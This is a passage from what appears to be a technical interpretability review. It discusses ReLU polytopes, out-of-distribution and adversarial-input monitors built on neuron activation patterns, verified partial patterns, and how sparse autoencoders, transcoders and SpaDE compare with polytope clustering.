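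Finlayson and colleagues then tested whether the basins affect what the model writes. A common way to make a model switch from English to Chinese is to add a fixed multiple of the direction between the two languages. They instead chose the multiple separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text not used for tuning, this raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% with the best fixed multiple to 77.9%, and lowered the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% to 6.6%. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to neither group. The improvement is small but statistically significant, and it comes from information about the regions that the direction alone doesn't provide.

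### When many boundaries coincide

Most boundaries seem to matter little on their own, since a path can cross many of them without changing the output much. A boundary may matter only when many others lie close to it. Even then, the changes to the network's map partly cancel if they are unrelated, and add up in full only if they all point the same way.

The density of polytope boundaries is therefore not enough to identify the important places. Many boundaries close together can have little combined effect, and a few neurons with large weights can produce a jump by themselves. This fits Gamba and colleagues' finding that the number of polytopes along a path hardly correlates with how nonlinear the network is along that path.

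One could still group polytopes, as Black and colleagues do, but draw the groups' edges where the output changes sharply instead of where the Hamming distance is large. These groups would be much coarser than single polytopes. They would also depend on the layer, since Janiak and colleagues found smoother jumps when they interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B than after the first. They could be defined without polytopes, because Finlayson and colleagues found their basins using only how fast the output changed. The neurons' boundaries would help explain how a network creates such regions.

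Coarser regions could still be too numerous to explain one by one. A short list of directions and thresholds would describe all of them if each feature had one threshold, independent of the others. Such a list would combine directions with the on-off behaviour that Black and colleagues wanted to include. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's values of p are much closer to 2 than to the independent case, so the point at which one feature takes effect depends on which others are changing with it.

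## Activation patterns as signals of unusual inputs

A classifier gives an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data (an out-of-distribution input). A network trained on cars but not scooters may confidently label a scooter a car. Since similar images tend to produce similar activation patterns, a pattern unlike those produced by the training data may indicate an out-of-distribution input. A detector built on this idea doesn't require anyone to interpret the patterns.

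The basic method has five steps:

1. Choose one or more layers of the trained network, usually near the output.
2. Run the training images through the network and reduce each neuron's activation to a bit.
3. Store the resulting patterns separately for each class, leaving out images that the network gets wrong.
4. Choose a Hamming radius.
5. For a new input, find the nearest stored pattern of the class that the network predicts, and flag the input if that pattern lies outside the radius.

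Suppose the monitored layer has eight neurons and the stored patterns for "cat" are 11010010, 11000010 and 11010110. The network then labels three new images "cat".

| Pattern of the new image | Distances to the stored patterns | Nearest | Result with radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11010011 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | Accepted |
| 10011011 | 3, 4, 4 | 3 | Flagged |
| 00101101 | 8, 7, 7 | 7 | Flagged |

The monitor flags the last pattern because the network predicted "cat", even though the pattern might be ordinary for dogs. With a radius of 0, the monitor would flag all three images. But the radius also has to stay small, because the number of patterns it covers rises quickly. Around a single 8-bit pattern, a radius of 1 covers 9 of the 256 possible patterns, a radius of 2 covers 37, and a radius of 4 covers 163.

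### Early monitors

Full patterns seldom repeat, so a monitor requiring an exact match across a whole network would flag nearly everything. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, avoided this by monitoring one narrow layer just before the output. This layer had 40 neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits and 84 in one that recognises German traffic signs, where they monitored only the quarter with the most influence on the output. They then increased the radius step by step on validation images, looking for a setting at which a flagged image was likely to be misclassified.

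They stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Looking up a pattern takes at most one test per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains. Enlarging the radius is also easy. Replacing each position of 001 in turn with a wildcard gives \*01, 0\*1 and 00\*, which together cover every pattern within distance 1. In practice these diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons.

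| Network | Radius | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A larger radius makes an alarm more informative, but the monitor misses more errors. The digit network made 119 mistakes on 10,000 images. Based on the percentages, the monitor caught 82 of them at radius 0, 44 at radius 1 and only 19 at radius 2. The stop-sign results look better, but their percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images, in which case 54.54% would mean that the network misclassified six of the eleven images that triggered alarms.

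Cheng and colleagues emphasised that an alarm is always genuine, in the sense that no correctly classified training image of that class had a pattern within the radius. They thought this would make the monitor easier to certify for use in cars. However, the guarantee covers only the pattern, not whether the network has made a mistake, and at radius 2 the digit network had classified 41 of the 60 flagged images correctly. They also measured how well the monitor caught mistakes on ordinary images rather than how well it detected unusual ones, and they did not compare it with flagging the images on which the network was least confident.

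A single bit can't distinguish a neuron that is barely on from one that is far more active than it ever was in training. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, a 2020 extension of the method, uses two or more bits to record which interval each activation falls in. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such monitors, notes that Hamming distance then no longer reflects how far apart activations are. If four successive intervals have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, for example, the neighbours 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in one.

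Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to convolutional layers in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*. A layer with 512 channels on a 28 by 28 grid has 401,408 activations. They kept only the largest activation in each channel and set the channel's bit to 1 if that activation exceeded a chosen percentile of the layer's values, which leaves 512 bits. The pattern no longer identifies a polytope, because the threshold need not be zero and hundreds of neurons share each bit.

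Olber and colleagues avoided flagging every new image by measuring the Hamming distance to the nearest training pattern and setting the cut-off with a validation set of unusual images. The best layers differed between networks and datasets, so they chose several and combined the results by adding scaled distances or by majority vote. Their conference slides describe a separate store of patterns for each layer and class.

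The detector was tested on 308 combinations of seven image datasets. Each combination used one dataset for training, another for unusual validation images, and a third for unusual test images. This test is stricter than usual because the detector must recognise a kind of unusual image it was not tuned on.

The usual score for such tests is the AUC, here the probability that a random unusual image gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. On the classifier VGG-16, the patterns averaged 0.914, and the next best method, based on the Mahalanobis distance, scored 0.884. This distance measures how far an activation vector lies from a class average, allowing for how activations normally vary. On ResNet-50, the patterns scored 0.8567 and ODIN, a method based on the network's confidence, scored 0.8561.

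The results behind these averages vary widely. For VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the patterns scored 0.836 and ODIN 0.915. With Tiny ImageNet as the training set, the patterns scored 0.929 and no other method exceeded 0.85. Results also depend on the settings. Olber and colleagues tried 16 configurations on each network and used the best ones in the comparison. Only 2 of the 16 beat the Mahalanobis method in accuracy on VGG-16, and 7 did on ResNet-50.

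### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

More recent work uses activation patterns to organise the training data and then checks the activations themselves. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older technique that records each neuron's smallest and largest values over a set of training images. These ranges form a box in activation space, and an input outside the box is suspicious. A single box around a whole class is too loose because it includes large empty areas between groups of images.

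For fully connected ReLU networks, the method therefore clusters the training images of each class by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns and builds one box per cluster. It uses complete linkage, which defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their most dissimilar members. This prevents long chains of neighbouring patterns from forming a single cluster. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class, rounded down, so 5,000 images give 70 clusters.

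Polytopes explain why this should help. Inside one polytope, every activation is an affine function of the input, so the inputs whose activations fall within all the ranges form a convex region. If the ranges of n neurons include both positive and negative pre-activations, the full set of such inputs can be split into as many as 2ⁿ pieces, each in a different polytope. Images with similar activation patterns differ in the signs of only a few pre-activations, so a box around them normally spans fewer polytopes.

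To score a new input, the method counts how many of its neuron values fall outside a box, or adds up how far outside they fall. Suppose a box allows 0.2 to 0.6 for one neuron and 1.0 to 1.5 for another. An input that produces the values 0.7 and 1.2 exceeds one upper limit by 0.1, while an input that produces 0.7 and 2.5 exceeds both upper limits by a total of 1.1. The method takes the lowest score among the boxes of the predicted class. An aggregated version does this for every class and averages the results, weighted by the network's class probabilities. If the network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and the scores are 10 and 30, the aggregated score is 18.

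For convolutional networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues replaced the bits with activation fractions, the share of positions in the image at which each channel is on, because shifting an image slightly would alter many individual neurons. They clustered images by these fractions and built the boxes from the fractions, each channel's lowest and highest pre-activations, and the activations just before the output. The benchmark results for convolutional networks therefore use counts of on-off states rather than binary patterns.

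They used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that supplies trained classifiers and two kinds of unusual image. "Far" images come from quite different datasets, such as handwritten digits or textures for a network trained on CIFAR-10. "Near" images resemble the training images but belong to other classes. The table gives the AUC, in percent, for the aggregated distance score and for the best of the eleven other methods in the main comparison.

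| Training data | Far: boxes | Far: best other method | Near: boxes | Near: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 93.5 (VIM) | 90.8 | 90.6 (KNN) |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6 | 82.9 (RMDS) | 80.3 | 81.3 (GEN) |
| ImageNet-200 | 95.1 | 94.0 (SCALE) | 84.1 | 84.8 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-1K | 95.1 | 96.5 (SCALE) | 77.9 | 81.4 (SCALE) |

KNN and RMDS measure how far an activation vector lies from those of the training images, while VIM, GEN and SCALE compute other scores from a network's outputs or activations. The boxes score best in four of the eight comparisons, three of them on far images. On near images for CIFAR-100, they score 80.26%, practically the same as the 80.27% from using only the network's highest class probability.

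The boxes also outperformed the other methods on near images for two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The aggregated count scored 82.3% on ViT-B/16 and 83.0% on Swin-T, while the best other methods scored 80.1% and 79.0%. On far images, VIM scored slightly higher on both networks. In these tests, Yahiaoui and colleagues used the output of the last transformer block, rather than activation patterns, both to cluster the images and to build the boxes.

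Clustering by on-off states made little difference even in the convolutional networks. On far images for CIFAR-10, it scored 94.5%, while clustering by other features scored between 94.1% and 94.3%. On near images for CIFAR-100, it scored 77.5%, the lowest of the four options, while clustering by the activations just before the output scored 78.8%.

### Bits or numbers

Olber and colleagues discarded activation magnitudes, pointing out that an example contributes nothing to the training of a neuron that is off for it. This is a reason to record which neurons were on, but not to ignore how active they were. Their detector beat several methods that use real-valued activations, but it also differed from them in the layers it used, its distance measure and its tuning, so discarding magnitudes may not explain the improvement.

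Other results favour continuous values. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) combined each neuron's output with its influence on the network's decision, recorded which of these values the training data covered, and reported better detection than 21 earlier methods on three benchmarks. In Yahiaoui and colleagues' tests, boxes built only from activation fractions reached 95.8% on far images for CIFAR-10, better than boxes built from the lowest or highest pre-activations in the same layers. On near images for CIFAR-100, activation fractions reached only 72.1%, worse than both alternatives. How often a channel is on may reflect an image's texture and style more than the object in it.

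There is no good evidence that binary patterns outperform continuous activations in general. A clean comparison would fix the network, the layer, the stored images and the nearest-neighbour rule, and change only whether the detector stores binary patterns or continuous activations. When Srivastava and colleagues compared the two for classification, binary patterns did slightly worse. The clearest advantage of binary patterns is that they need less memory and computing time. A pattern of 512 bits takes up 64 bytes, compared with 2,048 for 512 ordinary 32-bit numbers. Olber and colleagues' detector needed 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 217 for the Mahalanobis method.

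### Partial patterns as specifications

Another way to handle patterns that rarely repeat is to ignore the neurons that vary. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, defined a partial pattern by two sets of neurons, one that must be on and one that must be off. All other neurons, marked \* below, may be in either state. For the three "cat" patterns above, keeping only the states they share gives 110\*0\*10, which covers four full patterns. A partial pattern is therefore a group of polytopes, formed by selecting neurons as described earlier.

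The method uses a number δ between 0.5 and 1 to find such patterns. A neuron belongs to the "on" set if it is on for at least a fraction δ of the class's training images, and to the "off" set if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them. Lowering δ puts more neurons in these sets and makes the region smaller. With δ = 0.6, the "cat" pattern becomes 11010010, and only one of the three examples matches it.

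The trade-off is steep on MNIST. This table sums the per-digit results that Geng and colleagues report for the 10,000 test images.

| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, each fixed neuron is in its usual state for at least 99% of the training images in the class, but many images are exceptions for at least one fixed neuron. The 84% coverage given in the paper's abstract is for the digit 1 alone.

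Researchers use these patterns to prove properties of a network. They usually try to prove that its answer stays the same when every pixel of a given image changes by at most some small amount ε. The largest ε in the competition that supplied the test networks was 0.05 for MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and no two images of the same digit were that close. Proofs about the training images therefore cover no new images.

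Geng and colleagues instead used Marabou, a program that searches for counterexamples to claims about neural networks, to check every input that matches a pattern. Fixing a neuron as on or off makes this easier because the program no longer has to consider both cases. A ReLU that must be on, for example, passes its input through unchanged. For the digit 1 with δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every matching input as a 1, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 match. It also proved that no input can match the patterns of two different digits. With δ = 1, however, for every pair of digits there is an input that matches both patterns.

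A proof can also combine a pattern with a limit on pixel changes. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images for which a change of at most 0.05 per pixel was known to produce a wrong answer. When they considered only changed images that matched the δ = 0.99 pattern, they proved the network correct for all seven at that limit and for six at 0.3. The harmful changes still exist outside the pattern, so the network is no more robust, and the proof is useful only if something rejects inputs that don't match.

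CIFAR-10 was harder. No neuron was constant enough to give a pattern at δ = 1, and with δ = 0.9 only three of seven images passed at the largest ε tested, 0.12. The paper doesn't report how many images these patterns covered, but on MNIST, patterns with the same δ covered less than a tenth of the test images.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest set of neurons that still guarantees the network's answer when their activation states are fixed. A smaller set is more useful because it covers more inputs and indicates which neurons the answer depends on. For large networks, the method can only estimate these sets, because verifying them is still impractical.

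### Adversarial images

An adversarial image has been altered, often imperceptibly, to make the network misclassify it. Because such a small change is enough to change the predicted class, it might cross unusually many polytope boundaries. If so, adversarial images would have activation patterns unlike those of the originals, and a monitor could detect them.

Some evidence suggests that activation patterns can signal unusual inputs. Geng and colleagues show an altered image of a 1 that the network classifies as an 8. The altered image is closer to a training image than a genuine test image of a 1 is, but only the genuine image matches the activation pattern for 1.

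Cole's doctoral dissertation, *Cracking Open the Black Box* (2024), tested whether individual bits can identify adversarial images. Cole altered ImageNet images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. In ResNet-50, no single neuron's state could identify the altered images with 78% accuracy. Cole therefore selected every neuron whose state was at least slightly informative and combined their states by vote, which gave 91% accuracy.

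This classifier learned from examples of the attack, so it is not a general detector of unusual inputs. The attack also adds fine-grained noise to the whole image. Testing the classifier on images with random noise of the same magnitude could show whether the neurons respond to the deception or to the noise.

Cole also measured the boundary density between opposite points on a sphere centred on an image, and averaged it over many directions. A low density means the nearby polytopes are large. *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) had already proposed studying attacks through the arrangement of neighbouring polytopes.

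Cole compared 6,200 ImageNet images with adversarial versions from the DAmageNet dataset, using ResNet-18, which the dataset's makers had not used to create the attacks. At a radius of 1, polytope density was lower around the adversarial image in 87.05% of pairs, so adversarial images usually lay in larger polytopes than the originals.

| Radius of the sphere | Pairs with lower density around the adversarial image |
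|---|---|
| 0.001 | 61.0% |
| 1 | 87.1% |
| 16 | 74.7% |
| 64 | 37.1% |
| 256 | 49.0% |
| 512 | 62.3% |

The effect depends on the radius and reverses at 64. For comparison, the two images in a pair were typically about 500 units apart. The effect also appears only when one compares an adversarial image with its own original. Densities vary so much between images that the adversarial and original groups overlap almost completely, so a monitor that receives a single image can't use density to tell whether that image is adversarial.

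Cole moved an image along the direction of the attack and recorded the Hamming distance from its starting pattern. The distance grew fastest near the original image and then more slowly. Cole took this to mean that boundaries are densest around original images, whereas Novak and colleagues had found lower density near training images in a much smaller network. Part of the slowdown may come from the measure, because a neuron that switches on and then off again does not add to the final Hamming distance. The experiment also followed only the direction of the attack, so testing the guess about crossing many boundaries would require counting the boundaries both in that direction and along an equally long step in a random direction.

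### Language models

These detectors were all designed for classifiers, mostly of images, and rely on several things that a language model lacks. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and sorting patterns by predicted token would separate texts on the same subject. It is also unclear what should count as unusual for a model trained on much of the public internet. Storing the patterns would be a problem too, since GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons and its patterns for a billion tokens would take up about 4.6 terabytes. A practical monitor would have to select layers or summarise patterns, and those choices would affect its results.

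### Detection without meaning

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka took each neuron near the output to represent a high-level feature, and its bit to record whether the feature is present. On that reading, the neuron is the unit of meaning and the pattern is a list of units. Their method doesn't depend on this being true, because a monitor can still detect when a polysemantic neuron is on with neurons that had never been on with it before.

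A detector based on Hamming distance should also work if features are directions. The distance between two patterns may mainly reflect the angle between their activation vectors, so a vector that points in an unfamiliar direction would have an unfamiliar pattern. The control suggested earlier for GPT-2 Small, which replaces the trained boundaries with random hyperplanes, would help here too. If the detector worked equally well with random boundaries, its success would not depend on where training had put them.

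Explaining why a monitor raised an alarm would give better evidence that patterns carry meaning. For example, when a monitor flags a scooter that the network classified as a car, the mismatched bits might belong to neurons that respond to handlebars or to the rider. The detectors above output only a distance or a score, which could be large for reasons no person would recognise.

Geng and colleagues' verified patterns come closer to being units of interpretation, because the network provably classifies every input in a pattern's region the same way. But the proof doesn't show that the classification is correct. One MNIST test image is labelled 7 but matches the verified pattern for 1, and an attacker who altered a 7 until it matched that pattern would get past the check. Inputs can also share a classification without sharing a meaning. If a network had such a large bias towards "1" that it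 classified every image as 1, a pattern that fixed no neurons at all would pass verification.

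## Polytope groups compared with sparse dictionaries

A polytope group gives an activation vector a single label, such as "decimal point" or "reference to a figure", while a sparse dictionary gives it several, each with its own strength. Dictionaries therefore do much better on the third test, that units should combine into short descriptions. It is less clear that they do better on the other two tests.

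### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one hidden layer and learns to copy its input x, an activation vector from the network under study. The hidden layer usually has more neurons than x has entries. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, write the calculation in two steps:

z = ρ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first computes one pre-activation for each element of the dictionary, and the rule ρ sets most of them to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder then multiplies each column of W_dec by its entry in the code and adds up the results. These columns are the dictionary's elements, and each is a direction in activation space. Researchers often call these elements "features".

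Three sparsity rules are common. ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation, JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold τ, and TopK keeps the K largest. If the pre-activations are 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −2, ReLU keeps the first three, JumpReLU with τ = 1 keeps the first two, and TopK with K = 1 keeps only the 3.

Training adjusts both steps to minimise

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

summed over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty is often the sum of the code's entries or the number of entries that aren't zero, and TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of active elements. Penalising the sum has a side effect. Suppose an element of length 1 matches the input exactly, so the right strength is 1. With λ = 0.2, the training objective is (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 0.9, so the SAE underestimates the strength by a tenth.

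The earlier example with fur at twelve o'clock, wheels at four and leaves at eight shows a more serious limit. Suppose an SAE has found these three arrows and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, with ReLU and no biases. If only fur is present, the code is (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. If fur and wheels are both present, the code is (½, ½, 0) and the reconstruction has half the correct length. The code (1, 1, 0) would be exact, but the encoder can't produce it for this input. No other encoder weights would work for every mixture, because the correct strength of fur is a different weighted sum on each side of the fur arrow. Traditional sparse dictionary learning searches for the best code for each input. An SAE uses a single calculation instead, which takes less compute but sometimes gives the wrong code.

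SAEs can still find elements that people recognise. Templeton and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to extract millions of elements from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model talk about the bridge constantly.

### Clusters as a dictionary with one active element

Black and colleagues noted that their clustering is a kind of dictionary learning. Dividing activation vectors into N clusters is equivalent to learning a dictionary of N elements, only one of which can be active at a time.

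The equivalence is exact for k-means. Suppose the encoder gives every vector in cluster 3 a code with a 1 in position 3 and zeros elsewhere, and the decoder's third column is the cluster's centre. Each vector is then reconstructed as that centre, and the reconstruction error is the squared distance between the two. Budd and colleagues show that the SAE's training objective, without its penalty, becomes the k-means objective. Every vector in the cluster gets the same code, so the code doesn't record activation strengths either.

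With 1,000 clusters, one can describe 1,000 states. With 1,000 elements and three active at a time, the number of combinations is

(1,000 × 999 × 998) / 6 = 166,167,000

even before counting different strengths. Someone who explains the dictionary has 1,000 explanations to write. To make the same distinctions by clustering, they would need 166,167,000 clusters, and even six example tokens for each would take about a billion tokens.

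The large number of combinations is useful only if the elements keep their meanings when combined, since 1,000 random directions would give just as many. Black and colleagues agreed that one active element "clearly isn't optimal" for a description made of separate parts. But they thought clustering might still make sense if every combination of elements interacts differently with the network's thresholds, because each combination would then behave like a separate feature.

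### A duck on a sunny day

A commenter in the forum discussion gave an example of what clustering lacks. Suppose someone has a photograph of a duck and wants to turn it into one of a duck on a sunny day. If "sunny day" is a direction, they can add it to the activation vector, perhaps only if the vector passes some threshold. But if "sunny day" is a group of polytopes, it isn't obvious what to do, because the duck's vector is in one region, the vectors for sunny photographs are in others, and a region can't be added to a vector.

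As a possible solution, the commenter suggested that sunny photographs might have some subset of neurons in the same state, and that one could make the duck sunnier by switching those neurons to match. Such a subset is a partial pattern, like the ones Geng and colleagues later used as specifications. If the sunny pattern is 1\*\*0\*\*\*\* and the duck's full pattern is 01011001, switching the first and fourth neurons gives 11001001.

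This works in principle, but it has three difficulties. First, there may be no input with the new pattern, since many binary vectors correspond to no polytope. Second, if a pattern for "duck" requires the fourth neuron to be on, the two patterns contradict each other and can't be combined. Third, a pattern specifies a region rather than a vector, so one would still have to decide how sunny the picture should be.

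Sharkey called this one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. He suggested looking for directions in the space of activation patterns instead of clustering the patterns. Since a pattern can cover several layers, such a direction would roughly correspond to a pathway through the network. If no two directions involved the same neurons, one could understand the network by adding the directions together. But he strongly expected them to interact, and he didn't know how to get around this.

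The fur example shows how addition can fail. Give each of the three detectors a bias of −0.7 instead of zero.

| Features present | Pre-activations (fur, wheels, leaves) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.3, −1.2, −1.2 | 100 |
| Wheels | −1.2, 0.3, −1.2 | 010 |
| Fur and wheels | −0.2, −0.2, −1.7 | 000 |
| Fur at strength 2, and wheels | 0.8, −0.7, −2.2 | 100 |

Adding the patterns for fur and wheels gives 110, but the network's pattern when both are present is 000. Unlike the activation vectors, the patterns don't add exactly, because each detector applies its threshold after the features have interfered with each other.

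Göring and colleagues' sign-only score is more encouraging for Sharkey's idea, because the contributions of different neurons to it add up. But this additivity applies only to the final step, from a pattern to a class score. The duck example requires the pattern for two features to be the sum of the patterns for each, which the score doesn't show.

### Combinations and the next layer's thresholds

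The same table illustrates Black and colleagues' main argument against relying on dictionaries alone. *Toy Models of Superposition* had argued that understanding a network with superposition requires either removing the superposition or finding the network's overcomplete dictionary, which has more elements than the layer has dimensions. Black and colleagues thought finding the dictionary was crucial but not enough. Someone with a perfect dictionary who knows that fur is present still can't tell whether the next layer's fur detector is on, because that also depends on whether wheels are present and how strong each feature is.

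It is still possible to calculate the answer. If the active elements are d₁, d₂, … with strengths z₁, z₂, …, a neuron in the next layer with weights w and bias b has the pre-activation

z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + b

plus contributions from the decoder's bias and the reconstruction error. Each element adds a fixed amount per unit of strength, and only the final comparison with zero depends on the whole combination. With 64 active elements, this means adding 64 products for each neuron. Black and colleagues' complaint was that one has to do the sum. They wanted to predict a network's behaviour mentally, without running it, and for most combinations they saw no shortcut.

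How much this matters depends on the size of the interference. If features that occur together barely affect one another's detectors, the strongest relevant element is enough to decide nearly every case, and a dictionary with a list of thresholds is sufficient. Black and colleagues accepted that such an assumption might make polytopes unnecessary. They also expected the interactions to have some understandable structure, even if every combination was different. They therefore proposed using a dictionary and polytopes together, and suggested learning overcomplete dictionaries of activation patterns.

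The argument shows that a dictionary for one layer doesn't explain the next layer, but it doesn't show that polytope groups do. A group that contains both fur alone and fur with wheels gives the wrong prediction for one of them, and a group small enough to contain only one needs its own explanation.

### Learning the layer's map with a transcoder

A transcoder applies dictionary learning to what a layer does. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output y from the layer's input x:

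ŷ = W_dec ρ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

The training error is ‖ŷ − y‖² instead of ‖x̂ − x‖². Each element now has an encoder direction, which determines when it turns on, and a decoder direction, which it then adds to the output. An SAE trained on the layer's output has no such link back to the input.

This answers part of Black and colleagues' objection, because the transcoder includes a nonlinear step that lets its elements reproduce the effect of the layer's thresholds. For the three detectors with biases of −0.7, it could learn the detectors themselves, and its output would then be right for every mixture in the table. Each element adds its own direction regardless of the others, so the predicted output depends only on which elements are on and how strongly.

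But we still need to know which elements turn on. Each element's pre-activation is a weighted sum of everything in the input, so the fur element would still turn off when wheels appeared. A chain of transcoders has the same problem at every layer, because each transcoder's thresholds apply to a mixture of the earlier transcoders' outputs.

A transcoder also replaces the layer rather than describing it. It could copy a ReLU layer exactly by using the layer's own neurons as its elements, but then it would be just as polysemantic and no sparser. Researchers hope that a wider, sparser layer can give nearly the same outputs with units that are easier to interpret. Even if it does, its boundaries may lie in different places from the network's own polytope boundaries, and its outputs may differ from the original layer's on inputs unlike the training data. A transcoder is therefore more convincing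 as an account of what a layer does to ordinary inputs than as an account of where the layer's behaviour will change.

### The regions inside an SAE

Since an SAE is a small network with thresholds, it has polytopes of its own, one for each set S of elements that can be active together. The affine map for a set is

x̂ = W_dec P_S (W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

P_S has the same role as the mask D in a ReLU network. The map is continuous across boundaries only for ReLU. For example, a JumpReLU element with τ = 1 jumps from 0 to 1 when its pre-activation crosses the threshold.

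The example with fur, wheels and leaves has six regions if the SAE uses ReLU and no biases. Only fur is active between eleven and one o'clock, fur and wheels are active between one and three, and so on around the circle. If the SAE uses TopK with K = 1, the example has three regions, with boundaries at two, six and ten o'clock.

Budd and colleagues count 2ᵈ regions for a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE with d elements, and C(d, K) for a TopK SAE with K active elements. Both numbers are upper limits, since some regions may contain no points. A TopK SAE with 32,768 elements and 64 active has about 10²⁰⁰ possible sets of active elements, so switching to an SAE and studying its regions would not avoid the problem of too many polytopes.

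An SAE is easier to interpret because its regions share parts. The matrix for a region is the sum of one matrix for each active element, which is the element's decoder column times its encoder row. In the earlier example, 1,000 of these matrices are enough to build the maps for all 166,167,000 regions. The neurons of a one-layer ReLU network combine in the same way. A network with a huge number of regions can therefore still be interpretable, but it becomes harder to interpret when the parts have no clear meaning, as with polysemantic neurons, or when their effects depend on one another, as they do across several layers.

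For TopK, Budd and colleagues also describe the shape of the regions. Give each element a centre μ, which is its row of the encoder matrix, and a weight α, which acts like a head start. Define the adjusted squared distance from x to the centre as ‖x − μ‖² − α. Expanding the square gives

‖x‖² − 2(μ · x + b), where b = ½α − ½‖μ‖²

The part in brackets is the element's pre-activation if b is its bias. Since ‖x‖² is the same for every element, the element with the smallest adjusted distance has the largest pre-activation. A TopK encoder therefore selects the K centres with the smallest adjusted distances. If K is 1 and all the weights are equal, it selects the nearest centre, as k-means does. In this sense, a TopK SAE is a clustering method that assigns each vector to several clusters.

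### Local directions reconstruct better

An SAE uses the same dictionary elements in every region. Budd and colleagues studied methods that give each region its own directions, and proved what form the most accurate one takes. It divides the vectors into clusters, much as k-means does, and subtracts each cluster's mean. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to each cluster to find the directions along which its points vary most. If each direction kept adds a penalty of λ per vector, the best choice is to keep the directions with variance above λ. For example, if λ is 1 and a cluster has variances of 5, 2 and 0.1 along its main directions, the method keeps the first two.

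An SAE assigns an affine map to each region, so it can't reconstruct better than the best affine map for each region would. Budd and colleagues illustrated this with 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. The TopK SAEs had lower error than k-means, but higher error than k-means with a single local direction in each cluster.

Black and colleagues expected something very similar, with each polytope having its own set of interpretable directions. The theorem confirms that such directions can preserve more of the activations. But the first local direction in one cluster is unrelated to the first in another, so every cluster needs its own explanations. If a method kept three local directions in each of 166,167,000 regions, it would have about half a billion directions to explain, compared with 1,000 for the dictionary. The comparison also holds the regions fixed. If the number of directions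 were fixed instead, an SAE could make far more regions, and the theorem doesn't show which method would then be more accurate.

### What each type of SAE can find

An SAE's sparsity rule also limits which features its elements can match. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out these limits from the region of activation space where a single element can be active. An element that stands for one concept has to be active for that concept's vectors and no others, so those vectors have to fit the shape of the element's region.

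| Type of SAE | How it assumes concepts are separated | Can the number of active elements vary? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | By a flat boundary | Yes |
| JumpReLU | By a flat boundary | Yes |
| TopK | By angle | No |
| SpaDE | By distance | Yes |

The flat boundary matters for Black and colleagues' argument about scale. Suppose again that neuron 233 activates between 2 and 3 for dog noses and between 5 and 6 for metal poles. A ReLU or JumpReLU element that reads this neuron can isolate the poles but not the noses. If it turns on at 2, it stays on at 5, and if it is on only below 4, it is also on at zero, when neither object is present. TopK is more flexible because whether one element is active depends on the others. Hindupur and colleagues' description of TopK as separating concepts by angle is strictly true only without biases. Budd and colleagues' result implies that, with suitable biases,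 a TopK encoder can also distinguish between a near and a far point along the same ray.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, a compromise between a sparse dictionary and clustering, to avoid both restrictions. Each of its elements has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the input to every prototype. It multiplies these distances by −λ and converts the results into the closest set of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. If the squared distances are 1, 1.4 and 3 and λ is 1, the code is (0.7, 0.3, 0). With λ = 3, only the nearest prototype would be active, which amounts to assigning the input to one cluster.

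The first experiment used clusters of points in a plane, some closer to the origin than others. Hindupur and colleagues scored each element with F1, which combines the share of a cluster's points that the element detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU elements scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than about 0.5 on a cluster that no line could separate. SpaDE's best elements scored 1 on both clusters, and TopK did rather poorly on both.

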